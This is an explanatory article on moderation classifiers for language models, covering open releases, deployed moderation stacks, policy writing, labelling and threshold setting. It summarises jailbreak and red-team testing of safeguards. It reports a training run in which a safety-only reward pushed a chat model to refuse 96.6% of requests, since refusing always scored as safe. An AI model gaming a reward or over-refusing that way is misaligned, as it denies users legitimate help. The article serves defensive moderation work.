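# From research prototype to production: what separates open moderation classifiers from deployed content moderation for language models

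## What a research prototype and a deployed moderation system consist of

Content moderation is finding material that a service's rules forbid and deciding what to do about it. Websites that host posts, comments and videos have long done this with software, user reports and human moderators. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added new material to moderate. A user may ask for something the provider does not want to supply, and the model may produce something harmful even when nobody asked for it.

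The usual tool is a moderation classifier, also called a guardrail or safeguard model, which scores a prompt, a response or both for content that a policy forbids. Since 2023 companies and universities have published many of these, usually with their weights (the trained parameters), so that anyone can download and run them. A research prototype is a classifier or harm-reduction method that its makers publish for study and test mainly on fixed datasets. A moderation stack is everything that a deployed service uses to moderate: the written policy, the classifiers, the rules that route content between them, the actions, human review, monitoring and retesting. The stack is production-grade if its operator has shown that it meets stated limits for errors, cost, latency and robustness on live traffic, and has a process for keeping it within those limits.

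### Scores, thresholds and actions

In prompt classification, the classifier estimates whether the user's message breaks the policy. In response classification, it does the same for the model's reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Meta's first open moderation classifier, treats these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. In one of its illustrations, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant's reply is harmful because it suggests stealing one from a zoo.

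Some classifiers score the prompt and response together, which helps when a short answer means little without its question. A few also report whether the model refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows why refusal needs its own label. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless text, so a harm score cannot distinguish a useful assistant from an overcautious one.

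A classifier usually outputs a number, or something that can be converted to one. Shieldstral, a classifier that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes a yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes physical violence. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the score comes from the values the model computes for the words "yes" and "no", rescaled so that the two sum to one. Llama Guard similarly uses the probability of its first output word ("safe" or "unsafe") as its score. The operator then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through.

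Deciding what to do with a message is separate from classifying it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier for prompts, leaves that decision to the surrounding application, which can allow the prompt, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or pass it to a human reviewer. Two services with the same classifier and the same scores may therefore treat the same message differently.

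### How researchers measure a classifier

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1, which most papers emphasize, is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

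*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports recall of 90.5%, precision of 91.8% and a false-positive rate of 4.3% for a small prompt classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, which gives an F1 of about 91. If these rates come from one pooled test set, they imply that about 35% of its prompts were harmful. In a set of 1,000 prompts with 350 harmful ones, the classifier would catch about 317 of the harmful prompts, miss 33, and wrongly flag 28 of the 650 harmless ones. F1 depends partly on this mix. With fewer harmful prompts of the same kind, recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same, but precision would fall because wrong flags would make up a larger share of all flags, and F1 would fall with it.

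A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail.

### Open classifiers from Llama Guard to the present

The first tools developers used to moderate language models came from online comment moderation. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists Detoxify, Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Inan and colleagues criticized the commercial tools for not distinguishing the user's words from the model's, for each enforcing one fixed policy, and for running on small models. They also objected that outsiders couldn't retrain the tools, which were available only as paid or rate-limited online services.

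Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 to address these complaints. Its taxonomy, or list of harm categories, has six entries: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and their responses under this taxonomy, and Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. The categories are part of the classifier's input, so a developer can replace them.

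Inan and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On their own held-out prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's Moderation API. On OpenAI's public test set, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than the API, 0.847 against 0.856. On ToxicChat, a set of messages that real users sent to a chatbot, Llama Guard again beat the API but scored only 0.626, far below its result on its makers' data. The drop is due partly to a different definition of harm and partly to different users, but it isn't possible to tell from these scores how much each contributed.

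The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, followed with WildGuard in June 2024. Rao and colleagues had noticed that existing open classifiers handled plain harmful requests but did badly on jailbreaks. They assembled 92,000 labelled examples across 13 risk categories. About half of the training prompts were adversarial or paired with responses to adversarial prompts. They published both the data and the weights, whereas Meta had published only weights. On the adversarial prompts in their test set, Llama Guard scored an F1 of 32.6, Llama Guard 2 scored 46.1, and WildGuard scored 85.5.

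The WildGuard paper also came closer to testing a deployment than most prototype papers do. It used WildGuard to filter a chat model, Tulu 2, replacing the model's answer with a refusal whenever the classifier detected harm in the prompt or the response. On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, it fell only to 53.1%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%, or one prompt out of 250. The result is impressive for a fixed list of attacks, but the test prompts and WildGuard's adversarial training prompts were generated by the same method, and attackers in the simulation could not try again after being blocked.

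A recent example is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen Team released in 2025. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.19 million examples and supporting 119 languages and dialects. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", they use a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

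Scores depend heavily on the choice of mode. On Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, the largest model has a prompt F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older classifier in the same table. An operator could reasonably choose the mode that suits its own policy, but it would have to test on its own traffic to find out which mode that is.

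By 2026 these releases had settled into a common form. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, uses classifiers from NVIDIA, the Allen Institute, Carnegie Mellon University and Alibaba as baselines, and all of them take a prompt and a response and return a safety label. Some newer models accept a policy in plain words at run time. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model of this sort can match or beat much larger ones with a fixed taxonomy. ExpGuard, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, is a typical academic release. It includes code, weights, 58,928 labelled prompts with responses, and F1 scores on eight public benchmarks and a new one covering finance, medicine and law, where jargon can hide harm. For example, a request for ways to obscure "haircuts" in asset valuations looks innocent to anyone who does not know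 that a haircut is a reduction for risk.

Scores on the standard prompt benchmarks are now clustered near the top. The 0.8-billion-parameter classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* averages 90.9 over seven of them, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 averages 79.4 on sets with the same names in the Qwen Team's comparison. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a classifier with 395 million parameters performed about as well as a far larger one that reasons before it answers. Moderation may not need reasoning or, as the paper also suggests, the benchmarks may be too easy to reward it. A buyer who compares two prototypes by a point or two of average F1 learns very little about how they would behave in service.

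### Prototypes that change the model's answers

Some prototypes use methods other than classification. Researchers may train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, or have software revise an unsafe answer as the model generates it. These methods often still need a classifier to guide the training or trigger the revision.

The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to train a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. When the reward depended on safety alone, the share of responses that WildGuard judged safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% because refusing always counted as safe. A second reward, which also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, gave 98.1% safe responses with a refusal rate of 5.3%. A different judge, a large general-purpose Qwen model, rated only 86.5% of the second version's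 responses safe, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which model judges the responses.

To revise unsafe output, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses CARE, a method in which a classifier checks the text as the model generates it. When the classifier detects something unsafe, the software rolls the text back to an earlier point and prompts the model to reconsider before continuing.

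Refusal training and filtering complement each other in practice. In the WildGuard experiment, a version of Tulu 2 with safety training and no filter let 2.3% of attacks through, about the same as the version without safety training but with WildGuard as a filter. Combining the two reduced this to 0.7%, but the combined system also refused 1.7% of harmless prompts.

### One message through a deployed stack

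A deployed service combines several of these parts and adds people and procedures. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, states that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. The route below combines published designs, chiefly from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which briefly describes the company's own safeguards. A given service may skip steps or order them differently.

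Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a certain virus passes between people. An input classifier checks the message first. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall that decide only whether the content belongs to the sensitive domain. The virus question belongs to biology, so it should be flagged. Most such questions come from students or worried parents, but a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the operator can tolerate many of them.

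A slower model, which OpenAI calls Safety Reasoner, does the second check. It works through the written policy and judges the content against a detailed taxonomy. Here it would presumably classify the exchange as textbook epidemiology and let it proceed. If the user had asked how to make the virus spread more easily, the service might have blocked the request or given a deliberately limited answer. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

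As the chat model writes its answer, its own training may lead it to refuse, and a classifier also checks the output. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears. In the Qwen Team's tests, it flagged an answer only when it rated two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, so that one stray score would not stop a good answer. The software around the classifier decides whether to interrupt. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously instead, so the user gets the answer without waiting for the check. The company can step in afterwards if the check finds a problem, but the user may already have read the answer.

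When the output classifier flags a paragraph with a middling score, the service can withhold the answer, replace it with a refusal, or deliver it and queue the conversation for human review. The reviewer decides whether the flag was right and whether the account's history calls for more than a block. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, lists using a model as the only safety authority, without human review, as one misuse of its release. OpenAI's post doesn't describe human review of flags or action against accounts, so it doesn't show how much of this work people do.

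If the reviewer finds that the flag was wrong, the operator should add the virus question to its test set as a harmless example that the stack must let through. The operator should rerun the set whenever it changes the chat model, the policy, a classifier or a threshold, since any of these changes can break something that worked before. Such changes are routine. OpenAI writes that it often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts those policies as it learns more about the risks in production.

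The table compares the two kinds of system. The right-hand column lists what a deployed system needs in order to do its job, but operators' published accounts confirm only parts of it.

| | Typical research prototype | Deployed moderation stack |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A taxonomy that the researchers choose, often with 6 to 13 categories | The service's own rules, which change with its products, its users and the law |
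| Data | Fixed sets of public, synthetic and annotated examples | Live traffic and labelled samples from it |
| Threshold | A default label, or the setting that scores best on a benchmark | A setting for each harm and action, weighed against the number of users it would wrongly block |
| Cost | Parameter count, sometimes speed or memory | Compute and delay across all traffic |
| Tests | F1 or a similar score on public benchmarks | Benchmarks, internal test sets and trials on live traffic |
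| Adversaries | A fixed list of known jailbreaks | People who probe the service, see what it blocks and try again |
| Enforcement | None; the output is a label or a score | Blocking, refusal, rerouting, human review, action against accounts |
| Upkeep | Optional; improvements come as a new release | Monitoring, retesting and policy changes for as long as the service runs |
| Disclosure | Weights and a paper, often code and data | Selected descriptions and figures |

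### Open or closed, prototype or production

Whether outsiders can obtain a system is a separate question from whether anyone has shown that it works in service. The left-hand and right-hand columns therefore don't correspond to "open" and "closed", although many prototypes are open and many production systems are closed.

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which the company describes as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, its internal tool. In OpenAI's own tests, the models came close to Safety Reasoner, with a statistically insignificant lead on one public dataset and a slightly lower score on ToxicChat. The release is not a complete moderation system, because developers must supply the policy and decide what to do with the verdicts. OpenAI also cautions that the models are too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's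 content, and that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. OpenAI calls the release a research preview, and Mistral's documentation page, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), lists Shieldstral as a public preview.

Llama Guard is a prototype from Meta, which also ran production systems. Meta's in-house red team labelled the training data, but Inan and colleagues state that this work was separate from the company's red-teaming of its production models. Meta's deployment experience is therefore not evidence that Llama Guard went through the same tests as the production models.

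Keeping a system closed is no evidence that it was tested carefully. Rao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation API on their own test prompts and measured an F1 of 12.1, compared with 56.0 for the original Llama Guard. The API covers hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, while the test also covers privacy, misinformation and other malicious uses, so the low score does not prove that OpenAI tested poorly. It does show that a commercial service can miss nearly everything when a developer uses it for a policy it was not made for. Outsiders may also be unable to check how well a closed system performs. François and colleagues point out that Azure's service and GPT-4 gave developers no probability scores, which are needed to compute a precision-recall curve.

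François and colleagues observe that developers often use open and closed tools together, and that most closed models offered as online services have some built-in filters for input and output. For example, a start-up might put an open classifier in front of a closed chat model whose provider runs its own filters. The start-up can test its classifier in detail, but it can test the provider's filters only from the outside, and the provider may change them without notice.

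## Writing the policy and labelling the data

A classifier needs a policy precise enough to apply to one message at a time, and the policies that platforms write are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky's moderation policy has 3,014 words and Meta's has 26,298. Only 242 of Bluesky's words define the labels. The rest give the reasons for the rules, or the scope and exceptions of each one. A bare list of categories, like the six in Llama Guard, corresponds to the label definitions, which are the shortest part of such a policy.

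An operator can turn the policy into a classifier by paying people to label examples, having a language model generate labelled examples from the written rules, or giving a model the rules when it judges a message. Many systems combine these methods.

### Labelling real traffic by hand

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who built the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API, give the fullest public account of hand labelling in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They split three of the API's five main categories by severity and also wrote down what the policy allows. Sexual content, for example, has forbidden subcategories for material involving minors, acts that could be illegal, and legal erotica, and a permitted one for sex education and medical text. Subcategories like these can greatly reduce disagreement among labellers.

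When instructions were vague, annotators fell back on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels made it harder to train the model. The team therefore held regular calibration sessions to review borderline items and those on which outside annotators and in-house auditors disagreed. They used what they learned to add examples and sharper definitions to the instructions.

Agreement rates can mislead auditors when harmful text is rare. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, an annotator who marks everything safe agrees with the auditor 99.9% of the time. Markov and colleagues instead gave auditors, for each category, 10 items that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the model scored above 50%. They then computed the annotators' F1 against the auditors' labels. To find other labelling errors, the team periodically split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and used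 it to score the other. They audited a sample of the items where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled every disputed item.

Rarity also makes harmful examples expensive to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that the team sampled involved self-harm, so finding 100 of them at random would take about 250,000 labels. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. Each round went as follows:

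1. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the text with the latest classifier.
2. From this sample it picked some items at random, some that scored above a threshold for a category, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. It reweighted the picks using their metadata, in proportion to the square root of each group's size, so that the largest groups didn't crowd out the rest.
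4. Annotators labelled the batch, and the team retrained the classifier on the enlarged set.

To test this, the team started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 items from 500,000. About 40% of the actively chosen items were harmful, against 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. Threatening hate speech made up 0.67% of the actively chosen items, against 0.03% of the random ones, which is about 13 examples in a batch of 2,000 instead of fewer than one. The method can still miss harm that the classifier confidently scores as safe, because only the random picks can include it.

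The table shows what labelled traffic added. It gives the area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's production traffic as the training data grew.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled production examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
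| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Self-harm detection barely worked until the team added production labels. Some of the gain in the last column may come from having more data, but the synthetic examples added even more data and helped less in every category shown. They also had a narrower purpose, which was to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is hateful alone. Earlier versions had rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful, so the team attached the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket".

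The team also used domain adversarial training to make public data more useful. This method estimates a distance *L*<sub>d</sub> between the network's internal representations of public text and production text, and trains the network to minimise *L*<sub>c</sub> + 0.01*L*<sub>d</sub>, where *L*<sub>c</sub> is the usual classification loss. The production text does not need labels. When the only labelled data was public, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once production labels were available, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

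Hand labelling suits an operator with plenty of traffic and a fairly stable policy. A new service has no traffic to search, and a policy change can make old labels wrong. Outsiders can't repeat most of these measurements because OpenAI kept its production data private, though it released a labelled test set of web and model-generated text.

### Generating examples from written rules

Some harms hardly appear in traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used examples written by language models to train classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The process starts with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that sorts topics into restricted and permitted. In the paper's chemical-weapons illustration, restricted topics include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted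 chemicals, while permitted topics include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier that saw chemistry only in harmful examples could learn to flag chemistry in general.

The team has a model write queries across both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. This model was trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Another model filters out any refusals. The team then multiplies the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt, and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. These changes preserve the meaning, so each new version can keep its original label. The team also gives a model descriptions of known attacks and has it write new ones, including attacks spread over several turns. To reduce false alarms, the team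 adds harmless text collected from contractors rather than from production traffic.

When a new threat appears, the team can edit the constitution and regenerate the data. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, although that version also refused too many requests. Generated labels can evidently support a strong classifier in a narrow domain.

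Markov and colleagues, however, found that adding synthetic examples made their classifier worse. They generated twice as many examples as they had labelled by hand and took each label from the prompt that produced the text. They suspected that the noise in these examples did harm because they already had a large set of good labels. They were also working in 2022, with much weaker generators.

One remedy is to have a model check what another model wrote. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this for Roblox, an online games platform popular with children. They gave a language model the company's policy and asked it for prompts that might get round the rules. Three other models answered the prompts, and further models judged whether each answer broke the policy. The judges will have made mistakes, since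 GPT-4o, the team's reference for them, caught 90.4% of the violations that human experts had marked and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless answers. This pipeline produced about 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples for the resulting classifier, Roblox Guard 1.0.

For Shieldstral, Calvi and colleagues generated examples close to the line between two categories. A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it violates one category but not a neighbouring one, and writes a question about each category. The rewritten text, such as a message urging someone to set a house on fire while people sleep, is then used twice, with the answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. These pairs make up 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training samples. Training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1 on a validation set whose categories differ from the training ones, and adding the generated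 pairs raised it to 84.4. The same language models generated the pairs and the validation set, so part of the gain may come from the classifier's familiarity with their writing style.

### Reading the policy at run time

Roblox Guard, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard all accept a policy in the prompt, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. This is useful when products need different rules. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of dating content, which may be acceptable in a product for adults and inappropriate in one for children.

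The policy still has to be written carefully. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the rules, and a few short labelled examples of borderline cases. It also advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally", state which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and send ambiguous cases to manual review. Early tests suggest that the best length is 400 to 600 tokens, perhaps 300 to 450 words, although the models can handle about 10,000 tokens.

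Bluesky's policy is several times longer than that, so an operator in Bluesky's position would have to shorten it. Majumdar and colleagues' results suggest keeping the detailed rules and exceptions. Given only the label definitions, the general-purpose models they tested flagged far more random Bluesky posts than human annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flag rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators follow, so the researchers used those of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically.

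They also tried replacing the instructions with ten past moderation decisions for each label. The best model, Gemini 3.5, did about as well this way, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60 using the full written policy. Most open models did better with written rules, and long sets of examples made every judgement slower and more expensive.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes another classifier of this type. It bases each verdict on the policy in the prompt, so it may label a risk as safe if the policy doesn't cover it. However, OpenAI found that putting additional policies in the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

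OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests models on several policies at once and gives credit for an item only if the model matches the reference labels under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. Scores this low can still reflect high accuracy on each policy. If a prompt held ten policies and a model judged each correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten right for only 48% of items. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy on each.

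The table sets results on public benchmarks beside results on policies further from the usual taxonomies.

| Model | Public benchmarks (F1) | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 set; 79.9 on ToxicChat; 84.9 average in Mistral's text comparison | 94.1 F1 on Mistral's generated test; 43.6% exact matches on OpenAI's multi-policy test |
| Shieldstral | 84.9 average in Mistral's text comparison | 91.3 F1 on Mistral's generated test; 13 F1 on random Bluesky posts |
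| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 70.3 on OpenAI's 2022 set; 79.1 on ToxicChat | 79.6 F1 on Roblox's own test; 20.3 when trained without the synthetic data |

Mistral's generated test is meant to measure adaptability. Calvi and colleagues designed a separate taxonomy with 52 narrow categories and used different language models to write the texts. Each question has one text that matches it and one that does not match but is harmful in a closely related way. Shieldstral did well for its size, slightly behind gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety, which scored 91.8 according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Both of those models reason at length before answering. But the test texts are all generated, about half of them match the question, and another model had already filtered out any item it labelled differently.

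Shieldstral did much worse on a random sample of real posts. Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy and ran it on posts drawn at random, of which human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. It caught 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged 34% of all posts, and only 7% of its flags were right. Its F1 was 0.13, against 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of them actually unsafe, Shieldstral scored 0.91, about the same as on Mistral's own test. The random sample held only about 27 unsafe posts, so the recall figure is a rough estimate, but the flag rate is based on the whole sample. Social media posts with images also differ from chatbot messages, and Mistral trained the model on short questions, not a 3,000-word policy. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat 91.3 as a forecast for live traffic.

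A classifier trained on a fixed taxonomy is even harder to redirect. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on the random posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general model the researchers compared it with, scored 0.44.

In Nandwana and colleagues' ablation, Roblox Guard's score on their own test fell from 79.6 to 20.3 without the synthetic training examples generated from Roblox's policy. They present the 79.6 as evidence that the model generalizes without task-specific tuning, but the drop suggests that it relied on those examples. Removing them also cut the training set by nearly half, so some of the drop may come from having less data. Even so, 20.3 is probably closer than 79.6 to what another company with an equally unusual policy should expect before adding its own data.

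OpenAI cautions that a dedicated classifier trained on enough good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. It gives no figures, but the claim fits the gains that Markov and colleagues got from 60,000 production labels. An operator might reasonably start with a policy in the prompt, use it to find unclear rules, and collect labels for a dedicated classifier where errors matter most.

### One message under two policies

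Suppose a chatbot replies that it is technically possible to pierce an ear at home with a needle, then lists careful safety steps. OpenAI's user guide includes a policy on dangerous content for teenagers that allows safety advice, which the reply resembles. But the policy also forbids instructions for medical, cosmetic or body-modification procedures at home without professional supervision, and one of its labelled examples is almost exactly this reply. The correct label is therefore "invalid", meaning forbidden.

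Under the 2022 taxonomy of Markov and colleagues, the correct label is "safe", because the reply is not sexual, hateful or harassing, it doesn't show or support violence, and ear piercing isn't self-harm in the ordinary sense. Each label is correct under its own policy, so a classifier that flags the reply gets a true positive on a test set labelled under the teenage policy and a false positive on one labelled under the 2022 taxonomy.

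A few such categories can change a classifier's F1 score a great deal, even when the classifier flags the same messages. F1 can also be written as 2*T*/(*F* + *H*), where *F* is the number of items the classifier flags, *H* is the number the policy forbids and *T* is the number that are both flagged and forbidden. If a classifier flags 50 messages and the policy forbids 50, with 45 in common, its F1 is 90/100, or 0.90. If a stricter policy forbids 40 more messages, none of which the classifier flags, F1 drops to 90/140, or 0.64. If a looser policy instead permits 20 of the original 45, F1 drops to 50/80, or about 0.63.

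Published results differ just as sharply between test sets. In the comparison by Nandwana and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 scores 79.4 on OpenAI's 2022 test set and 3.5 on Roblox's, which covers political figures, profanity and attempts to lead users off the platform. ShieldGemma falls from 82.1 to 55.5. Roblox Guard ranks last of seven models on OpenAI's set and first on Roblox's.

Markov and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they compared their classifier with Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Their classifier did better on data labelled under their own taxonomy, while Perspective did better on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's data. Some comparisons were only approximate, because OpenAI's taxonomy had no "toxic" category and Perspective had none for self-harm. An operator can't correct for such differences by adjusting someone else's F1 score, so it has to label a sample of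 its own traffic under its own policy.

### When labellers disagree

People also label the same message differently under a single policy. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two people agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The annotators in the Bluesky study, who were researchers rather than professional moderators, reached a high kappa of 0.813 across 4,000 posts.

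That figure includes many easy posts. Majumdar and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge which of two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed. The annotators' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. For example, Gemma labelled one crude post about Christ "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it "rude" because of its language. One annotator accepted both labels and the other preferred Gemma's. When one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the annotators agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

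The rules the models cited help explain these splits. In the disputes over rudeness, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions to it. A policy team could use such a pattern to find the clause that needs rewriting.

Most datasets hide this disagreement. Roblox's test set uses the label chosen by at least two of three experts, so a split vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Calvi and colleagues removed training samples when a language model's output contradicted the existing label. This removes mistakes, but it may also remove borderline messages on which careful people disagree. They preserved some of the variation between datasets by putting a strictness level in the instructions, strict for jailbreaks and lenient for response quality. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a "controversial" label for borderline messages, so they don't have to be labelled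 "safe" or "unsafe".

Disagreement between annotators also makes scores harder to interpret. If two careful annotators label 5% of a test set differently, a classifier that matches one of them perfectly will have only 95% accuracy against the other's labels. A lead of one or two points on such a test may depend on whose labels the researchers used.

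## Setting the blocking threshold for real traffic

Once an operator has a policy and a classifier that follows it reasonably well, the operator has to choose the score above which the service blocks content. Benchmark results are a poor guide to this choice because benchmarks contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for classifiers that handle text, images, audio and video, lists the share of unsafe items in eight earlier benchmarks. The share ranges from 39% in OpenAI's 2022 moderation set to 100% in five others. Among the real user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm.

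### Precision at real prevalence

Prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful under the policy, determines how many of a classifier's flags are right:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Precision is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, close to the figures for HaloGuard 2.0. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or 94.7%, and its F1 is about 92. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the same classifier would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful exchanges but also flag 499,500 (5%) of the 9,990,000 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to 1.8% and its F1 to about 3.5. If the service blocked every flagged exchange,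 it would block more than 55 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier would wrongly flag 4,995 exchanges a day, and its precision would be 64%. The table gives the precision for other combinations, all at 90% recall.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
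| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |

When harm is rare, a tenfold drop in prevalence cancels out a tenfold improvement in the false-positive rate. An operator that wants 90% precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

These calculations hold only if recall and the false-positive rate are the same on real traffic as on the test set, and they may not be. Shieldstral's low precision on random Bluesky posts came from a high false-positive rate as well as low prevalence.

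### Recall at a low false-positive rate

The example above kept recall at 90% to isolate the effect of false positives. But an operator that raises the threshold to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.05% will also miss harmful messages with middling scores. Two classifiers could have the same F1 score on a balanced benchmark and both catch 90% of harmful messages at a false-positive rate of 5%, but at 0.05% one might still catch 75% while the other catches 20%. On the service above, the first would catch 7,500 harmful exchanges a day and the second 2,000. A buyer should therefore ask for recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.05%.

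Most test sets are too small to measure very low false-positive rates. OpenAI's 2022 set has about 1,600 items, roughly 1,000 of them harmless. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would most likely flag none of the harmless items. Observing 100 false positives at that rate would take about 200,000 harmless messages.

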